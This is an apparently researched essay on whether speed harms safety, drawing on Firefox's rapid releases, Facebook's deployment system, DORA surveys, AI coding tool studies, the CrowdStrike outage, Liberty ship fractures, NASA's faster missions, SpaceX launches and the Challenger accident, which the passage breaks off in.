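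The trials missed the two COVID-19 vaccine harms because they had too few people, not because follow-up was short. Two months was long enough to see either harm, since heart inflammation usually began within days of the injection and the clots within about two weeks. About 22,000 volunteers received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in its main trial, where the expected number of these clots was 0.09. One volunteer did have such a clot, but researchers couldn't tell from a single case whether the vaccine had caused it.

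Following the same volunteers for another year would have done little to settle that question, and more than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in January 2021. Monitoring during the roll-out settled it much sooner. In April 2021, US regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases among nearly seven million doses.

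## Software released more often

Software companies, like the regulators who monitored the vaccine roll-out, learn about many faults only after release, but they can usually replace a faulty version within hours. Many now release a new version every few weeks, and some update their websites many times a day. The best-studied case is the web browser Firefox. In 2011 its maker, Mozilla, went from roughly one major release a year to one every six weeks, so researchers can compare the same product before and after the change.

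### How the new schedule worked

Mozilla began releasing Firefox more often partly to compete with Google's Chrome, which had frequent releases and was taking Firefox's users. From Firefox 5 onwards, each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, Nightly, Aurora and Beta, before its general release. About 100,000 people used Nightly, a million used Aurora and ten million used Beta. Engineers switched off any feature that wasn't ready and left it for the next version.

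Each version therefore got at least 18 weeks in the test channels, even though a new one came out every six weeks. A change made on the last day of Nightly still got 12 weeks. This is the overlapping plan from the fault-discovery model, in which a company can release more often without testing less. Mozilla gave up some testing time. Earlier versions could spend a year in alpha testing and another in beta, according to Clark, Collis and colleagues in *Moving Targets*. But each new version also contained much less that was new.

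The schedule also seems to have reduced the pressure on programmers, because a feature that missed a release had to wait only six weeks for the next one instead of a year. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about the change, reports that developers felt less pressure to push in half-finished features before a deadline. Security reviewers could also spread out their work instead of facing twenty reviews in one month.

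### Firefox before and after

Three studies compare Firefox's records from before and after the switch. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) used crash and bug reports. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests, most of them manual. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues) traced 72,114 bug reports and feature requests to the releases that dealt with them.

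| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a crash-related bug reported after release | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
| Typical running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | Khomh and colleagues |
| Median test runs per day | 51 | 127 | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| Different tests run on a version | almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 270 (Firefox 5), falling to 100 (Firefox 12) | Mäntylä and colleagues |
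| Median wait between a finished fix and its release | 54 days | 104 days | Da Costa and colleagues |
| Median time between releases of any size | 40 days | 42 days | Da Costa and colleagues |

Users did not run into significantly more bugs with rapid releases. Khomh and colleagues counted the bugs linked to crash reports after each release and divided by the number of days until the next one. They compared 25 traditional releases with 11 rapid ones and got a p-value of 0.3. Crashes per day didn't differ significantly either. With so few releases, the comparison could have missed a moderate increase. However, 23 of the 25 traditional releases were small updates to a version people already used, and the rapid releases did about as well while adding new features.

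Crash rates adjusted for the number of users look similar across releases. *Rapid releases and crashes*, another blog post, gives 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for Firefox 4.0.1, 1.4 for Firefox 5.0.1 and 1.6 for Firefox 6. Its author had expected the crash rate to rise. Robert Kaiser, who monitored the crashes daily, replied that such rates are too unreliable to compare, partly because they also depend on how much malware users have. But he agreed that all the releases were about equally stable.

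Mozilla was also putting more work into Firefox. The average number of programmers active each month rose from 145 to 227, and the company started projects to reduce crashes and memory use. Quality might have improved if Mozilla had made these changes while keeping the old schedule, so the steady bug count doesn't prove that releasing more often did no harm.

The shorter running time before a crash is the clearest bad sign, though it covers only sessions that ended in a crash, so it doesn't mean that Firefox crashed every six minutes. One Mozilla engineer blamed major changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule. Another suspected the roughly 30 branches of the code that teams now developed in parallel, which could clash when Mozilla combined them. The second explanation fits the theory that overlapping work causes faults where the parts meet, but we can't tell from the data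 which engineer was right.

Repairs would be expected to get faster if programmers find recent mistakes easier to fix. However, programmers fixed a smaller share of the bugs in rapid versions. Almost every older version had at least half of its reported bugs fixed, and no rapid version did. An engineer explained that hard bugs were now being pushed to later releases. That would also make the typical repair look faster, because the slow repairs drop out of the figures. The crash data end only six months after the first rapid release, and if the bug records end at about the same time, they also miss some slow repairs that were finished later.

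### Fewer tests and longer waits

After Mozilla began releasing Firefox more often, its testers ran more tests per day but repeated a much shorter list. They used exactly the same list for Firefox 11 and Firefox 12. The list for Firefox 4 was longer partly because people tested that version for longer, and the number of different tests per day hardly changed after the switch. Mozilla had also automated some tests, such as those for different languages. But a Mozilla engineer told Mäntylä and colleagues that the team had deliberately cut tests of older features to concentrate on areas prone to failure.

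Mozilla also lost most of its volunteer testers. About 1,900 people recorded test results for Firefox 4, but no rapid version had more than 34 testers. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate. In experiments, extra testers can make up for hurried work, so losing volunteers may matter more than the shorter list. The engineer valued the narrower focus but said that Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release, so the first users of each version were in effect testing it.

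Finished fixes took longer to reach users under the faster schedule because they had to pass through three test channels. A fix that enters Nightly needs 12 to 18 weeks (84 to 126 days) to pass through all three, and the median wait was 104 days. Before 2011, Mozilla had put many fixes into small updates between major releases, and these fixes waited a median of only 25 days. Under the faster schedule, programmers started and finished their repairs sooner, so the total time from report to release was almost the same as before.

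Because of those small updates, Firefox users were already getting a release about every six weeks before 2011. That year, new features also began to arrive in small batches instead of one large batch a year. The Firefox studies are therefore better evidence about the size of releases than about their frequency.

### Security flaws

Bugs that attackers can exploit do more harm than most crashes, and Clark and colleagues expected rapid releases to contain more of these bugs. Each rapid release added about 290,000 lines of code on average and removed 160,000. They compared these releases with the Extended Support Release, a copy of Firefox that Mozilla makes about once a year for organisations that dislike frequent changes. Mozilla then adds almost nothing to the copy except security fixes.

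Over the same period, people disclosed 465 flaws affecting the rapid versions and 420 affecting the slow one. All but 45 of the flaws in the rapid versions were also in the slow version, so they must have been in older code that the two shared. Clark and colleagues think new code is safer at first because attackers need time to learn it. If Mozilla replaces the code often enough, attackers have to keep starting again.

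This comparison is seriously limited because the slow version was a copy of a rapid one, so it contained everything that rapid development had added by then. The study can show whether it is safer to stop changing a browser for a year, but not whether Firefox would have had fewer flaws if Mozilla had developed it more slowly.

Flaws in new code also take time to find. Firefox 19 introduced 35 known flaws, and 70 percent of them were found only once version 21 was out, 12 weeks later. Across all of Firefox, an average of 22 flaws were disclosed every six weeks in the two years before the switch, and 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues don't consider this a substantial increase, because the numbers varied widely and most of the flaws were in old code. The increase is still more than a third, though the reason may simply be that people were looking harder.

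Frequent releases can improve security by delivering fixes sooner. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues found in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* that users adopted new browser versions faster under rapid release, so fewer of them were using a version with known security flaws. Speed matters especially for browsers whose code is public, because an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw before users have received the fix.

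### Browsers on a two-week cycle

These three browsers were due to move from four-week to two-week release cycles in 2026. Microsoft planned to move Edge on 27 August, Mozilla moved Firefox on 1 September, and Google moved Chrome on 8 September. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) explain that Google made the change because AI tools and outside researchers now report so many flaws that it has more repairs to send out, and because a shorter cycle leaves attackers less time to exploit each flaw after its repair becomes public. AI tools could also shorten the grace period for new code if attackers use them to learn how the code works.

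None of the companies says it will do the same work in half the time. Microsoft says each Edge release will contain about half as much new material (Thurrott, *Microsoft Edge is Moving to a 2-Week Release Cycle in August*). Mozilla calls its change an experiment and says nobody should rush unfinished work (Brinkmann, 2026, *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September*). Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) adds that some recent versions needed several unscheduled updates, including six for Firefox 152. The new schedule partly replaces these with regular releases.

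But the testing window has become much shorter. According to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, a Firefox version now spends two weeks in Nightly and two in Beta, about four weeks in total, compared with 18 in 2011. A late change may get only two weeks of testing instead of 12. Some features will still be tested for longer, because programmers can leave a risky feature switched off for several cycles while they work on it.

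The results from 2011 are weak evidence that the new two-week schedule is safe, because Firefox kept a long testing window at the time. By late November 2026, Mozilla had released only seven versions on the new schedule, too few for a firm comparison.

### Continuous deployment at Facebook

Some companies use continuous deployment, releasing each change as soon as it is ready instead of on a schedule. According to InfoQ (2017), Facebook used to pick 500 to 1,000 urgent changes to its website by hand each day and release the rest weekly. This became too much work as the company grew, so Facebook moved to an almost continuous system.

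In that system, every change must first pass automated tests. Facebook's employees then use the new version, and any fault they find stops the release. Next, the new version goes to 2 percent of the live site, where monitoring tools check for problems, and finally to everyone. According to @Scale's *Conveyor* (2021), the summary of a talk about Facebook's system, releasing often also makes faults easier to trace.

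Facebook's mobile apps provide a better test of frequency, because the company sped up their releases in steps. Rossi, Shibley and colleagues describe in *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (2016) how the Android app went from a release every eight weeks to one every week over four years. They found that release frequency had no direct effect on software quality or programmers' productivity. They attribute this to the fact that releasing often forces a company to automate its testing and release work. Facebook's website had a similar record, by the company's own measures, as its engineering staff grew about twentyfold.

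Three of the six people who wrote the mobile study worked at Facebook, and the study did not compare Facebook with a similar company that kept the old schedule. If Facebook improved its tests while it sped up, the better tests could have hidden some harm from faster releases. The results still show that a skilled company can release an app every week without a visible loss of quality if it also pays for the automation.

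### What the DORA surveys add

Facebook is an unusual company, but DORA surveys teams of all kinds. Besides deployment frequency, change lead time and change fail rate, DORA asks how long a team takes to recover from a failed deployment. It has also added a rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made to fix a bug users had encountered. DORA's 2024 report sorted respondents into four groups based on how similar their answers were.

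| Group | How often it deploys | Change fail rate | Recovery from a failed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever needed, often several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams had the lowest failure rate and the slowest had the highest, the pattern DORA is known for. But of the two groups in between, the faster had twice the failure rate of the slower, so even in these data speed and stability don't always rise together. DORA had to decide which of these two groups to call "high" and chose the faster.

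Recovery time may matter more than the failure rate. Suppose an elite team deploys every working day, or 250 times a year, and 5 percent of its deployments fail. If it fixes each of those 12 or 13 failures within an hour, its users have trouble for at most 13 hours a year. A low-performing team that deploys four times a year has only one or two failures, but if each lasts between a week and a month, its users have trouble for 11 to 48 days. This favours the fast team if the harm grows with time, as when a shop can't take payments, but not if the harm is immediate, as when a medical device gives the wrong dose.

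The figures are respondents' estimates of their own teams' performance, and many respondents may never have checked the records. Respondents also choose to take part, and people who like DORA's methods are probably more likely to do so. A company that released too quickly and went out of business can't answer. Both the self-reporting and the selection of respondents, like differences in skill between teams, could make releasing often look safer than it is.

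### AI coding tools

AI coding tools provide another test of speed because they let programmers write code much faster. DORA's 2024 survey estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2 percent lower stability and 1.5 percent lower throughput. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still lower stability. The surveys' usual weaknesses apply, but DORA belongs to Google, which sells AI coding tools, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain the finding of lower stability.

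DORA suspects that larger changes are the cause, since a programmer with an AI tool can produce a lot of code at once. If that is right, the tools speed up programming but remove one of the main reasons frequent releases can be safe, which is that each change is small.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) examined code instead of opinions. It compared about 800 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with about 1,400 similar projects that had not. The difference-in-differences method takes the change in the adopters after they started using Cursor and subtracts the change in the other projects over the same months. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and trends that affect both.

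In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by about 30 percent and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 40 percent, and both stayed high. He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down later as warnings and complexity built up, which offset some of the early gain.

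An increase in code-checker warnings doesn't show that more defects reached users, because many warnings concern style or possible future problems. Larger projects also have more warnings, so some of the increase may only reflect the extra code. Developers chose when to adopt Cursor, and if they did so just as they began a burst of ambitious work, that work could explain part of the result.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional programmers, found no such harm. Participants who added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant finished about 30 percent faster than those who worked without one. Other programmers then extended the code without AI and without knowing how it was written. They took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and the quality of their work did not differ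 significantly. But this was one small task, so the experiment couldn't detect problems that build up over months, as they did in the Cursor projects.

Code written by AI agents can work and still be insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Songwen Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 200 tasks from real software projects. The best-performing agent wrote working code for 61 percent of them, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were both working and secure. However, the researchers had picked tasks in which human programmers had originally introduced a security flaw, so the results don't show that AI agents write less secure code than people do.

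The tools in all of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have improved a great deal since. None of the studies of code counted faults that reached users. A company that puts more AI-written code through the same tests and reviews as before may release no more faults per change, but could still release more in total. If its reviewers can't keep up, faults per change will rise too.

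### What makes frequent release safe

The companies that release often without obvious harm rely on similar precautions. They keep each change small and run automated tests on every one, because nobody could repeat thousands of tests by hand each day. They also release each change to a few users first (a staged rollout) and make changes easy to reverse.

Mozilla, for example, sends each new version of Firefox to 25 percent of users on a Tuesday and to everyone on the Thursday. If a new feature causes trouble, Mozilla prefers to switch it off remotely, which is less risky than sending out a hurried repair. Suppose 100 million people use Firefox and a fault affects one in 100,000 of them. About 250 people in the first group will encounter it, and if Mozilla notices in time, the other 750 won't. But faults that take a month to appear, or that Mozilla doesn't monitor for, will still reach everyone.

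Reversing a change doesn't always reverse the harm. In May 2018 a fault at Facebook set new posts to public by default for 14 million people, some of whom then published things they had meant only for friends. Facebook could restore the old setting, but that couldn't restore the privacy of any posts that strangers had already read. A fault like this doesn't crash the software, so a tool that detects only crashes would miss it.

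The worst recent failure came from an update released without a staged rollout. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the data files that Falcon used to detect new attacks to every customer at once, often several times a day. InfoQ, summarising the views of companies that practise continuous deployment, warns that many failures happen because engineers don't treat configuration as carefully as code. CrowdStrike's data files posed a similar risk, since they could crash a computer just as a new version of the program could.

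The faulty file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. It tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated checker should have rejected the file but had a fault too. Earlier files had caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to look for it.

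CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed. They crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights several days later.

The company had a reason to hurry, because attackers can use a new technique on any computer that can't yet detect it. But a short delay would not have reduced protection much. If the company had sent the file to 1 percent of computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the rest would have waited perhaps an hour longer for the update.

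## Safety records of fast-built ships, spacecraft and infrastructure

A shipyard can't withdraw a bad weld from a ship at sea the way CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file. People who build ships, spacecraft and roads can't undo most of their mistakes, so haste should do more harm in their work than in software. They also build few copies of each design, which makes their safety records hard to analyse. The main exception is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship. American yards built about 2,700 of them during the Second World War, when German submarines were sinking large numbers of Allied merchant ships.

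### Liberty ships

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) used archive records from the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship), one of the largest yards.

| Liberty ship built at Calship | Days from start to delivery | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|
| First, delivered February 1942 | 273 | 1,735,000 |
| Fastest, delivered June 1943 | 31 | 406,000 |
| Last, delivered May 1944 | 48 | 475,000 |

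Calship's first ships took a long time to build largely because the yard was unfinished, not because anyone was taking extra care. Calship started building them before it had all its cranes and workshops. The twentieth ship took 157 days, and the twenty-first, begun two weeks later, took 119. Thompson attributes all the gains in speed up to that point to the completion of the yard.

By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered hull fractures serious enough to sink or endanger them, and another 291 had suffered lesser ones. Together these were about 15 percent of the fleet. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships built at Calship, 63 fractured, 19 of them seriously.

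Ships that Calship built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to fracture. Thompson's estimate adjusts for how long each ship served, when the yard began it, and whether that was before or after design changes in 1943. For a ship begun before the changes, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the estimated chance of a fracture within two and a half years from about zero to almost a third. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a working paper, and the version published in the Journal of Political Economy has new estimates. In that version, Thompson (2001) concluded that part of the yards' measured productivity gains came from a reduction in quality.

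Hours of labour are an imperfect measure of how rushed the work was. They fell partly because Calship bought bigger cranes and more welding equipment. Yards also used automatic welding machines more, which weakened some critical joints and could have made ships weaker even if nobody had been rushing.

### Why the ships cracked

Direct evidence also links haste to bad welds. Some welders earned bonuses for fast work, and a few cheated by "slugging", or laying welding rods or lumps of iron in the groove between two plates and welding over them. This was much quicker than filling the groove properly, but it left a weak joint. In 1943 a court in Baltimore convicted one of nine welders accused of slugging. Supervision was also poor. At Calship, some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take their qualifying tests.

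The inspectors lowered their standards too. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, wrote to inspectors and yards that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than full durability. Officials at the US Maritime Commission, which ran the shipbuilding programme, discussed the letter and raised no objection.

But the steel was also brittle in the cold. Harris, Grogg and colleagues argue in *Revisiting (Some of) the Lasting Impacts of the Liberty Ships* that welders were unfairly blamed. US government scientists tested 83 steel samples from 48 damaged ships of several types. About 90 percent of the samples would have been brittle at 7°C, and the sea was colder than that where several ships broke. Most of the steel would have passed the standards of the day, which didn't test for brittleness in the cold because engineers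 didn't yet understand it.

The design made this worse. About half of the serious fractures began at the corners of cargo hatches, where stress concentrates. A crack that would usually stop at the edge of a plate in a riveted hull can run straight into the next plate in a welded one.

Brittle steel doesn't rule out bad welding as a cause of the fractures, contrary to what Harris and colleagues say. A crack needs a place to start as well as brittle steel to run through, and a bad weld can easily provide one. According to *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), the Navy's board of investigation blamed a combination of notches and steel that was sensitive to them. Brittle steel alone also wouldn't explain why the Calship ships that took fewer hours to build fractured more often, unless those ships happened to get worse steel.

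Still, the yards didn't have to slow down to prevent most of the fractures. Thompson estimates that the 1943 design changes cut the chance of a fracture from a third to about a tenth among ships that took the same number of labour hours to build.

Speed did also add to the damage by increasing the number of ships that needed repair. Calship had begun about 180 ships by the time the changes took effect, all with the weakness in the first design. The Maritime Commission had also chosen welding partly because it was quicker than riveting, before anyone had much experience of large welded hulls.

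Building the ships quickly was probably still worth it, because more careful building would have left the Allies with fewer ships when they badly needed them. Thompson estimates that the expected cost of fractures never exceeded 3 percent of the labour needed to build the first ship, while labour per ship fell by more than 70 percent. The Navy's board counted 26 deaths from structural failures across all 4,694 merchant ships it reviewed. Cushing reports this count on the blog of a health company founded by the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser, but the figure is the board's own.

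### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In the 1990s NASA tried to fly many small, quickly built spacecraft instead of a few large ones, a policy known as "faster, better, cheaper". In late 1999 it lost two of them at Mars within three months. The next year David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that advises the US government, examined whether failed missions had been developed too quickly for what they were trying to do.

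To allow for differences in complexity, the study scored more than 40 missions on 21 features, such as mass, power and data rate. It ranked each spacecraft against the others on every feature and averaged the ranks into a complexity index between 0 and 1. Smart, Fryer and Born, in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, give the curve that Bearden fitted to the development times:

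months = 20.4 × e^(1.24 × complexity)

The curve predicted about 20 months of development for the simplest spacecraft, 38 for one with a complexity score of 0.5, and 71 for the most complex. Its R² was 0.455, so complexity explained a little under half of the variation in development time. This figure doesn't measure how strongly speed was linked to failure. The evidence against speed was that failed missions tended to be complex and to have taken less time than the curve predicted.

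Smart and colleagues repeated the analysis for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They used 14 of the original 21 features, because several measured nearly the same thing, and left out two missions that lacked data. The R² fell to 0.070, meaning that complexity explained only 7% of the variation in development time. Only half of the failed missions had a below-average cost or schedule for their complexity, which is roughly what one would expect if low cost and short schedules had no effect on failure.

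Goddard also found that Bearden's index mostly tracked how heavy a spacecraft was. Half of the missions weren't NASA's, and some were small satellites designed to work for only hours or days. Goddard had a reason to defend quick missions, since it ran a series of them, but its criticism is fair. If two reasonable ways of scoring complexity give such different results, neither is a reliable guide to whether a mission was too fast. A later Aerospace Corporation chart in Bitten's *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (2008) covers about two decades of missions and has an R² of 0.72, but that measures only how well complexity predicts development time.

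The individual missions show another problem. The table compares the development times of the nine planetary missions in Goddard's data with the times from Bearden's curve.

| Mission | Complexity | Actual months | Months on the curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 18 | 71 | Worked |
| Deep Space 1 | 0.90 | 33 | 62 | Worked |
| NEAR | 0.89 | 36 | 62 | Worked, but reached its asteroid a year late |
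| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 30 | 62 | Lost |
| Clementine | 0.89 | 18 | 62 | Mapped the Moon but never reached its asteroid |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 30 | 53 | Lost |
| Advanced Composition Explorer | 0.75 | 45 | 52 | Worked |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 36 | 51 | Worked |
| Lunar Prospector | 0.67 | 30 | 47 | Worked |

Both lost spacecraft took much less time to develop than the curve predicts, but so did most of those that worked. The most complex, Mars Global Surveyor, was also one of the two quickest to develop, and it orbited Mars for nine years. No planetary mission in the data took as long as the curve predicts, so we can't tell whether a slower one would have done better.

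### Spacecraft that can't launch late

Planetary missions have less freedom to take extra time. Mars and Earth line up well for a launch only about every 26 months, so a team that needs three more months may have to wait two years. Most satellites in Earth orbit can simply launch later. Bitten compares the two groups:

| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 10 | 56 |
| Average schedule overrun | 3.9% | 38.3% |
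| Fully successful | 30% | 84% |
| Partly successful | 40% | 7% |
| Failed completely | 30% | 9% |

If both groups were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce such a low planetary success rate only about one time in a thousand. Bitten and three colleagues, in *The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (2003), say that fixed launch dates appear to be one cause. This is plausible because Bitten found that costs grow most while engineers are assembling and testing a spacecraft, which suggests that many problems appear only then. A team with a fixed launch date has little time left to solve them.

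The destination affects a mission's difficulty as well as its deadline, so this is not quite a natural experiment, even though the positions of the planets have nothing to do with how well engineers work. A Mars lander has to travel for months, enter an atmosphere at high speed and land by itself, because radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer it. Among NASA's missions, the average complexity score was 82 percent for planetary spacecraft and 60 percent for those in Earth orbit. The failures might therefore have been just as common without the deadlines.

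The success rate depends heavily on which missions are in the sample. Another comparison in Bitten's presentation, made after the 1999 losses, gives a planetary success rate of 50 percent instead of 30. In a group of ten, one mission changes the rate by ten percentage points. In that comparison, planetary missions took 41 months on average and Earth-orbiting missions took 46, so the two groups differed much less in development time than in their freedom to run late.

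A better test would compare equally difficult missions with different amounts of slack. Nobody seems to have found enough of them, but NASA's next Mars landers, the Mars Exploration Rovers Spirit and Opportunity, show that a short schedule can work. NASA built them in about 34 months, while a spacecraft with their complexity score of 0.81 would typically take about 81 months on the later Aerospace chart. Shortly before launch, The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* quoted someone describing the rovers' place on that chart as "a sea of red dots of failure".

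Both rovers landed safely in January 2004. NASA had designed them to work for 90 days, but Spirit lasted six years and Opportunity more than fourteen. Before the launch, Bearden had been more optimistic than the chart suggested, telling Aviation Week that the project was very fast but had enough money. According to Bitten, the project's cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. NASA hired staff early, ran two or three shifts a day and built extra equipment for testing. This matches the case in the fault-discovery model where a company halves its testing time but doubles its effort. The team could also reuse parts of earlier designs.

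The European Space Agency built its Mars Express orbiter in four years instead of the usual six. The project manager said the team had been under heavy pressure but hadn't dropped any planned tests. The orbiter worked for more than twenty years, although the small British lander it carried, Beagle 2, never made contact after landing. The project shows that a short schedule needn't mean less testing, though one success can't show that haste is safe.

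### Construction schedules and bonuses for finishing early

There is very little evidence on whether building infrastructure faster makes it less safe. Many researchers have measured whether construction projects finish late, but few have followed a bridge or road for years to see whether a rushed schedule led to more defects. Such studies would be slow and difficult because a fault in concrete can take decades to appear.

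Road contracts show that builders can work much faster when paid to. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared similar highway contracts in California. Contractors finished 30 to 40 percent faster where the state rewarded early completion, and the benefit to drivers exceeded the extra cost. But that benefit is mainly saved travel time, so it doesn't show whether the roads wore out sooner.

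After the 1994 Northridge earthquake brought down part of the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles, the contractor C. C. Myers had 140 days to rebuild it, with a bonus of $200,000 for each day saved. It finished in 66 days and earned a $14.8 million bonus. The shipyard welders' bonuses for speed show that this kind of payment can be dangerous. A highway agency can reduce the danger by inspecting the work before it pays, but concrete already covers some defects by then.

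Evidence on rework is mixed. Peter Love's 2002 survey of 161 Australian construction projects found that rework costs didn't differ significantly between procurement methods, some of which let builders start before the design is complete. This is mild evidence against overlapping design and construction causing a lot of rework, but the figures came from questionnaires, and procurement method is only a rough sign of how much the two stages overlapped. Nepal, Park and Son (2006), in *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance*, surveyed people working on building projects in Singapore and linked schedule pressure to defects, cut corners and work done out of sequence, but the findings rest on respondents' opinions, not counts of actual faults.

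The best evidence on injuries concerns overtime, a common way to speed up a late project. Dembe and colleagues (2005) analysed 13 years of survey data on American workers and found that jobs with overtime had a 61 percent higher injury rate than jobs without it, after adjustment for age, sex, occupation, industry and region. Most of the workers weren't in construction, and employers may use more overtime in jobs that are dangerous for other reasons. A shorter project also exposes workers to the site for fewer weeks, which could offset some of the extra risk. None of these studies can be used to estimate how many more defects or injuries a bridge project would have if its schedule were 20 percent shorter.

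### Rockets that fly often

Rockets are the clearest engineering case that combines a high launch rate with a good record. SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 165 times in 2025, about once every two days, and recovered the reusable first stage on all but three flights, according to Newser. The current version, Block 5, had flown successfully 541 times and failed once by February 2026, according to Nexairi Mentis' *SpaceX’s relentless pace*. That record puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.9 percent.

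The Falcon 9 rocket had a worse record when it flew less often. SpaceX lost two of the first 29, along with their cargo, one in flight in 2015 and one on the launch pad in 2016. It was launching fewer than ten a year at the time. Both losses came within about six years of the first flight. Block 5, a newer version that flies far more often, had one failure in its first seven and a half years, so its record is better per year as well as per flight.

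Flying more often may have made the rocket more reliable, since engineers learn from each flight and can inspect the stages that return. But reliability also makes a high launch rate possible, because a company usually stops flying after a failure while it looks for the cause. The early rockets were also a new design, while Block 5 first flew eight years after the original Falcon 9. Launch rate is closer to release cadence than to development time, and most flights repeat a design that SpaceX already knows well, whereas a Mars lander may be the only one of its kind.

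Of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025, 123 carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. The company can try its most heavily used boosters on those flights before it risks anyone else's satellite, much as a software company tries an update on its own staff. Starlink flights are also why the launch rate is so high, and the rate can drop when the company needs fewer of them. Wall (2026) reports in *A vision of the future* that November 2026 was the first month in four years without a Starlink launch on a Falcon 9.

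A launch counts as successful if the cargo reaches orbit, even if the rocket causes harm afterwards. In February 2025 SpaceX lost control of a Falcon 9 upper stage after it had delivered its satellites, and pieces of it fell on Poland. Nobody was hurt, and the mission still counts as a success. Launch records also omit injuries to the people who build the rockets. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX since 2014, and some workers blamed the company's hurry. SpaceX's site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with an industry average of 0.8. That site builds Starship, which is still in development, rather than the Falcon 9.

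## Accident investigations that blame the schedule

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what happened between a deadline and a failure, which records of launches and accidents don't show even when they suggest that hurry is dangerous. Investigators seldom find that anyone knowingly chose speed over safety. More often, they find that people under a deadline neglected a particular safeguard, such as giving concrete enough time to harden.

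### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape.

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight cheap and routine, which required frequent launches, and it planned to fly 24 times a year by 1990. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency, and it probably couldn't have managed the 15 it planned for 1986. Some workers put in 72 hours a week or more, and 45 of Challenger's parts came from other shuttles. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle's planned launch.

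The pace of flights limited what NASA's managers knew about the joint, although it did not make the joint leak. They held the main readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in the same kind of joint. With a longer gap between flights, the reviewers would have had this evidence. Theory predicts this loss of feedback when stages of a project overlap.

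The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, complained that NASA might not be able to launch until April.

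Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission that a senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

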